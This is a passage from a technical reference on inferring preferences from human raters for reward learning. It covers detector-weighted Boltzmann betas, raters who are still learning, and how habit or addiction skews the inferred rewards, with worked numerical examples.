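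A calculation, also original to this reference, shows how the method can overturn a majority of labels. Three labels favour the biased answer and one favours the sound answer, and the developer looks for the reward difference that best explains all four. With a common beta of 1, the best fit gives the biased answer a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward 1.10 higher than the sound answer's. Changing the common beta changes the size of this difference but not its sign.

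Now suppose each biased label has a beta of 0.1 and the sound label has a beta of 0.9. If the two rewards start equal, each label pulls on their difference in proportion to its beta. The three biased labels pull with a combined strength of 0.3 and the sound label with 0.9, so the estimate moves towards the sound answer and settles with its reward about 1.68 higher. The order reverses whenever the ratio of the sound label's beta to a biased label's beta is larger than the ratio of biased labels to sound labels.

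These betas no longer describe how consistently a rater chooses. In the Boltzmann rule, beta is fixed before the rater chooses, and the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 100%. In Horter and colleagues' method, beta depends on which answer the rater picked. At the fitted difference, the formula gives a 46% chance of a biased label and an 82% chance of a sound one, which add up to 128%. The method is better understood as a way of weighting evidence than as a model of a person.

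The detector sets the weights, so it supplies the normative judgement about which choices to trust. If it had classified the other answer as biased and the betas had been swapped, the same four labels would have put the majority's answer ahead by 4.2 instead of 1.10. The researchers also chose the threshold and steepness for how well these separated sound preferences from biased ones on questions with known answers.

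The results depend heavily on how accurately the detector recognises bias. The language model's score rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the detector recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by one point or less on the four that it recognised with less than 55% accuracy. The detector also has to judge the choice itself. In the smaller experiment, the benefit disappeared when the researchers scored only how likely a question was to provoke bias, because this lowered the weight of sound and biased answers alike.

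Many of the questions had a right answer. For example, someone can't be more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, even though most people say otherwise. Horter and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism, but defend their method by arguing that it reinterprets choices only where psychologists have long documented errors. There is no such standard for a preference for longer answers, so a detector that treated length as a bias would correct raters who chose longer answers out of habit, but would also overrule those who wanted the detail.

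Habit is also hard to detect in this way because the detector examines one comparison at a time. A single choice of a longer answer looks normal, and only the rater's other labels could show a habit. A developer could give the detector the rater's recent history, or lower beta for labels that repeat the last kind of choice. But a rater with a sincere preference would also make the same kind of choice repeatedly, so to justify the lower weight the developer would need to repeat a comparison without telling the rater, or change the rubric, and see how the rater responds.

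### People who are still learning

All the methods so far treat a rater's way of choosing as fixed. New annotators are often still learning what the instructions mean, and users may not know what they like until they have tried it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from the choices of someone who improves over time, without seeing the rewards that person receives.

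Their first kind of person is a no-regret learner, whose average regret per choice, compared with always taking the best action, falls towards zero. The observer can identify good actions by simply assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret from doing this is at most 1 more than the person's.

The observer can't learn how large the rewards are. Suppose the person always chooses the same action. They have no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others 0, and also if all the actions are worth the same. A developer could learn from such a person which answer to give, but not how much worse another answer would be.

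The second kind of person chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using reward estimates that become accurate. Such a person still sometimes takes worse actions, slightly worse ones more often than much worse ones. The observer can therefore recover the rewards by measuring how often the person takes each action and inverting the rule. To do this, the observer must know beta and fix the sum of the rewards, because the choices determine neither.

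Early mistakes affect the estimated rewards less as the person makes more choices. Suppose there are two actions, beta is 1 and the true reward difference is 1. The person picks at random for the first 100 choices, then learns the rewards all at once. After 1,000 choices they have taken the better action 70.8% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.89. After 10,000 choices the implied difference is 0.99. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way under their assumptions, although it shrinks more slowly when the person rarely takes some actions.

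Learning can even make a person's choices more informative about their preferences. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, describe two buttons that each produce an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows that the buttons make no difference presses either one and reveals nothing about their taste. Someone who is still learning gets an apple from the left button and, if they like apples, becomes more likely to press it again. An observer who sees the fruit can infer the person's taste from this change in behaviour. Cached values should reveal preferences in the same way, since this person acts on stored reward just as a caching rater does. But an annotator who learns from a reviewer's approval would reveal what the reviewer approves of, which need not be what the annotator prefers.

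An observer inferring a reward from a learner's choices has to account for the learning. In a grid world with 25 possible rewards, Giles and Chan's observer started with a 4% chance of identifying the right one. When it wrongly modelled the learner as a stable Boltzmann chooser, it did barely better than 4% after 181 attempts. Assuming a somewhat inaccurate learning rule worked far better, much as assuming an approximately correct bias did in Chan and colleagues' simulations. The learner's earliest attempts were the most misleading, which supports the common practice of letting people practise before collecting their data.

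### When habit or addiction stops the learning

Entrenched habit or addiction can violate both of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' assumptions. This is this report's inference, because their paper covers neither habit nor addiction.

A rater with a habit might keep picking an answer worth 0.4 when the other is worth 0.9. Each choice adds 0.5 to the regret, so the total reaches 500 after a thousand choices and the average stays at 0.5. An observer who trusts the rater's latest choice will name the worse answer as the better one. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that the observer does about as badly as the rater.

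A milder habit can break the second assumption while the rater still responds to reward. If the repeating rater has a habit weight of 1, an observer who counts its choices will overestimate the reward term by 0.44. The habit term doesn't fade, so the error remains however long the observer watches. A habit that does fade, such as a caching rater's under regular feedback, causes no lasting problem.

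In Redish's model of addiction, further experience makes the estimates worse. Suppose an observer assumed that the drug user in the earlier example was a learner converging on the Boltzmann rule. From the user's choices after 100 uses, the observer would conclude that the drug was better than the alternative by about 3.5, when it is worse by 1. In the bounded version of the model, the error stops growing, but the estimates never become accurate.

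The observer can't rule out these cases by waiting for the choices to settle, because a rater whose choices have stopped changing may have finished learning or may have formed a habit. Practice before data collection leaves the same uncertainty, since it gives raters time both to understand the task and to fall into a routine. Changing the rubric partway through would help to separate learning from habit, provided that the raters understand the change and want to follow it.
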